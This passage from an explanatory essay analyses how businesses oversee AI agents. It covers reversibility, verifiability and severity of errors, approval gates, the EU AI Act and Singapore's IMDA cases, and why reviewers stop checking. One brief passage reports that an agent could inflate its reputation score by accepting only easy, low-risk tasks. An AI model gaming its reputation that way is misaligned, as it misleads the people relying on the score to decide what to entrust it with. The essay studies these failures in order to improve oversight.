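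Tomašev and colleagues also use reversibility to decide how a system responds to failure. If a reversible part of a task fails, the system can hand it to another agent automatically. If the part is irreversible and critical, the system must stop or call a person. Agents doing routine, reversible work can keep standing permissions, whereas agents in fields such as healthcare get access only for the task at hand. Tomašev and colleagues propose this as a design and report no experiment that tests it.

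Under the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. This is narrower than requiring that they be able to reverse the output's effects. If a system scores job applicants, a manager can reverse a low score before anyone acts on it, but changing the score achieves little once the rejected applicant has taken another job. Overseers must also be able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar, which prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones.

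Verifiability gets the least attention of the three properties. IMDA's framework lists five risk factors for impact and five for likelihood, but none covers how hard it is to check the agent's work. The framework does warn elsewhere that people who let an agent write software for them may lack the expertise to review the code. Article 15 of the EU law concerns a system's general accuracy, which is different from whether a user can check a particular action. Someone using a system that is right 99 percent of the time may still have no way to find the wrong answers.

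Dayos, a company in IMDA's framework that automates office software, comes closer to using all three properties. It scored every type of request to its IT department on how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of cases biweekly |
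| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between programs | Finds the cause and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Errors in handling access requests may do lasting damage, although Dayos reasons that Tier 1 errors do none because every action in that tier is reversible. If the agent gives an employee access to the wrong folder, the mistake could last until the next audit, or longer if the reviewer doesn't pick that case. Dayos can withdraw the access in seconds, but the employee may already have read the salaries of the whole department. The reversibility score covers only the setting, so it doesn't account for what people do before the setting is corrected.

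Tomašev and colleagues deal with errors discovered late through a dispute period. The system treats a task as successful unless the principal challenges it within a set time. An error found after that lowers the agent's reputation score, which may discourage carelessness but doesn't repair the loss.

Two of the schemes are still changing. In October 2026, Singapore launched a starter kit for testing agents, which checks which tools they used, what data they accessed and what decisions they made (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026). The kit could fill part of the gap in verifiability. The government is also strengthening its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026).

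The EU postponed its rules before they took effect. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* dates the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, to 24 July 2026, and it came into force three days later. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 12, 14 and 15. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. A shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk even then.

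### When people rationally stop checking

Approvals and audits help only if people do them properly. Article 14 mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But a worker without this bias may still skip checks because the effort outweighs the benefit to them. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) work out when this happens.

In their model, a worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. More effort finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. For a worker who has handed over the task, checking is worth starting only if

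share of AI results that are wrong × gain from redoing one × rate at which checking finds errors > cost of effort.

Suppose an employee gains 8 points for a correct decision on a refund and loses 6 for a wrong one, so correcting a wrong decision is worth 14. The employee gets 75 percent of decisions right, and redoing one takes effort worth 2.5 points. Redoing a wrong decision therefore gains 0.75 × 14 − 2.5, or 8 points, on average. Checking subtracts 1 point per unit of effort and at first finds errors at a rate of 0.5 per unit.

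| AI's accuracy | Calculation | Benefit per unit of effort | Employee's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.35 × 8 × 0.5 | 1.4 points | Check |
| 85% | 0.15 × 8 × 0.5 | 0.6 points | Don't check |

As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to find, so the employee stops looking for them. In the formula for expected loss, *v* falls because *p* has fallen. Less checking may still suit the shop if the AI is accurate enough, but it becomes a problem when the shop loses more from a mistake than the employee does.

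Another hypothetical employee is just as accurate but works faster, spending only 1.25 points of effort on each decision, and is very bad at spotting the AI's errors. The shop gains 14 points from a correct decision, loses 12 from a wrong one, and also loses points equal to 30 percent of the employee's effort. Huang and colleagues use these values in their illustrations.

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Value to the employee | Value to the shop |
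|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 75% | 3.25 | 7.13 |
| An AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| A better AI, unchecked | 70% | 3.80 | 6.20 |

The employee prefers to do the work when the AI is weaker. When the shop pays for a more accurate AI, the employee hands everything over to it, and the share of correct decisions falls from 75 to 70 percent. An employee who was good at finding errors could have used the same AI to raise that share.

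In this example, the employee also switches suddenly from delegating nothing to delegating everything when the AI's accuracy passes about 66 percent, so the shop would see no gradual decline to warn it. That result depends partly on the model's assumptions. When Huang and colleagues make each additional bit of delegation cost more than the last, the employee hands over only part of the work at first.

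The model hasn't had a real test. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate its values from data on clinicians who read chest X-rays, but they describe this as an illustration, not a validation. Their example is one clinician who read 38 cases. A case counted as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. The clinician got 17 cases right alone, the AI got 14 right alone, and the clinician got 15 right with the AI's help. The clinician also spent about a third less time on each case when using the AI. This fits the idea that people accept lower accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

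One remedy in the model is to reward checking itself, which makes people check more and shrinks the range of cases in which AI lowers quality. This requires a record of the checking, and a shop has to be careful about what it records. If it pays employees for opening each refund file, they will open files whether or not they check the refunds. It could instead plant a few wrong refunds among the real ones and reward employees for finding them.

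### Severity, unreliable labels and overload

Severity may seem to matter more than all three properties, since an order for 10,000 kettles deserves more attention than a typo in a draft, even if the order can be cancelled. *L* multiplies everything else in the formula, so a shop should estimate it first.

The severity of an error isn't enough to determine which safeguard to use. Suppose two errors would each cost $10,000, one in a payment that nobody can recall and one in a database with a good backup. The payment needs approval beforehand, while the database needs someone to notice the error before the backup expires. A company that knew only the cost might require approval for both or rely on the log for both.

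Expected loss is a poor guide when the possible loss is very large. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million has an expected loss of $100, the same as in the example with *L* at $10,000, but the shop wouldn't survive losing $100 million. Christiano's argument doesn't cover such losses either, because it relies on learning from mistakes. The shop should limit them directly. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's framework, does this for an agent that runs its payroll. Before each month's run, the director of human resources sets a maximum for the total bank transfer, and hardware outside the agent's control blocks anything above it. The limit holds even if nobody can tell why the agent tried to pay more.

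A second objection is that the labels are unreliable. Sufi disagreed with most of the registry's "restorable" ratings, and the developer of Magentic-UI has to guess in advance how each type of action will behave. A shop can allow for labeling errors in its estimate. If "restorable" is correct only 80 percent of the time, and the undo repairs nothing otherwise, *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.72 and the expected loss rises from $48.70 to $58.96.

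An employee wastes a minute on an approval if the shop wrongly labels an action irreversible, but the shop may lose $10,000 if it wrongly labels one reversible. It therefore makes sense to treat an action as irreversible until someone has tested the undo, and to test again when the tools change. IMDA likewise recommends a new review after changes to a model, a tool or the business around it.

The objection that approvals overload people is harder to answer, because stricter labels lead to more approvals. The gates that Waghmare and Sufi simulated already interrupted an ordinary run about 1.6 times on average. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests start approving them out of habit. Approving a request without thinking takes time but does not change *p*.

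Asking for fewer approvals, and choosing them better, leaves time to check each one. Suppose a shop's agent takes 300 actions a day: 200 edits to internal notes, 90 routine emails and ten payments above $500. Approving everything at a minute each would take five hours. The shop can instead rely on the log and saved copies to find and undo bad edits, and restrict the emails to a template that takes the amount and recipient from the order. An employee can then spend three minutes on each payment, half an hour in all, and read the invoices properly.

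How an agent asks for approval also matters. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's cases, explains complex commands in plain language before it asks the user to approve them. For a database backup, it states that the command won't change the original data. The explanation saves time, but it comes from the system that proposed the command, so it could be wrong in the same way as the command. CodeBuddy also lets users approve some commands permanently, which reduces interruptions. A separate monitor can ask for approval again if a later version of an approved command looks suspicious.

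IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who accepts everything within two seconds probably isn't reading. But a low rejection rate can also mean the agent is good. Planted errors would help here too, because only a careful reviewer would catch them.

### Why success with code doesn't carry over

A year with few losses can result from few errors, good safeguards or both, so a year of good code from an agent may not be enough reason for a shop to skip much of this. Suppose 5 percent of the agent's code changes contain an error that would cost $1,000. The version history records 99 percent of the errors, tests catch 95 percent of those in time, and an undo repairs 99 percent of the damage.

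| Work | *pL* | *q* | *v* | *r* | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | $50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | $3.45 |
| Emails to customers | $50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0 | $50.00 |

If the shop moves the agent from code to customer emails, the expected loss becomes more than 14 times as high, even though the agent makes errors just as often and each would cost the same. The earlier figure of $3.45 was low mostly because the code had a version history and tests, which the emails don't have.

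The error rate may also rise, if Wei is right that AI learns fastest where checking is easy. If nobody can check the new work, a clean history is weak evidence that the agent does it well. After 1,000 pieces of advice without a complaint, the shop still wouldn't know how many were wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues see a related problem with reputation scores, which an agent could raise by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They argue that a good general reputation may not be enough to trust an agent with a high-stakes task, and they suggest replacing the single score with separate credentials for particular skills. A credential for writing code would then count for little when the shop chooses an agent to handle refunds.

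A gradual rollout has the same limit. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for less critical systems and without access to outside tool servers. It is now extending them to other agencies and adding tools one at a time. Experience from the first phase is good evidence about more programmers doing similar work, but weaker evidence about a new tool, because the tool may let the agent do something that nobody can undo.

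The shop can get better evidence by testing the agent on refunds before letting it issue them. For a month, the agent could propose refunds while employees decide each case without seeing the proposal. An expert would then decide the cases where they disagreed and check a sample of those where they agreed, since both can be wrong. This would give the shop an error rate for refunds instead of code, without the agent sending any customer a wrong payment during the test.
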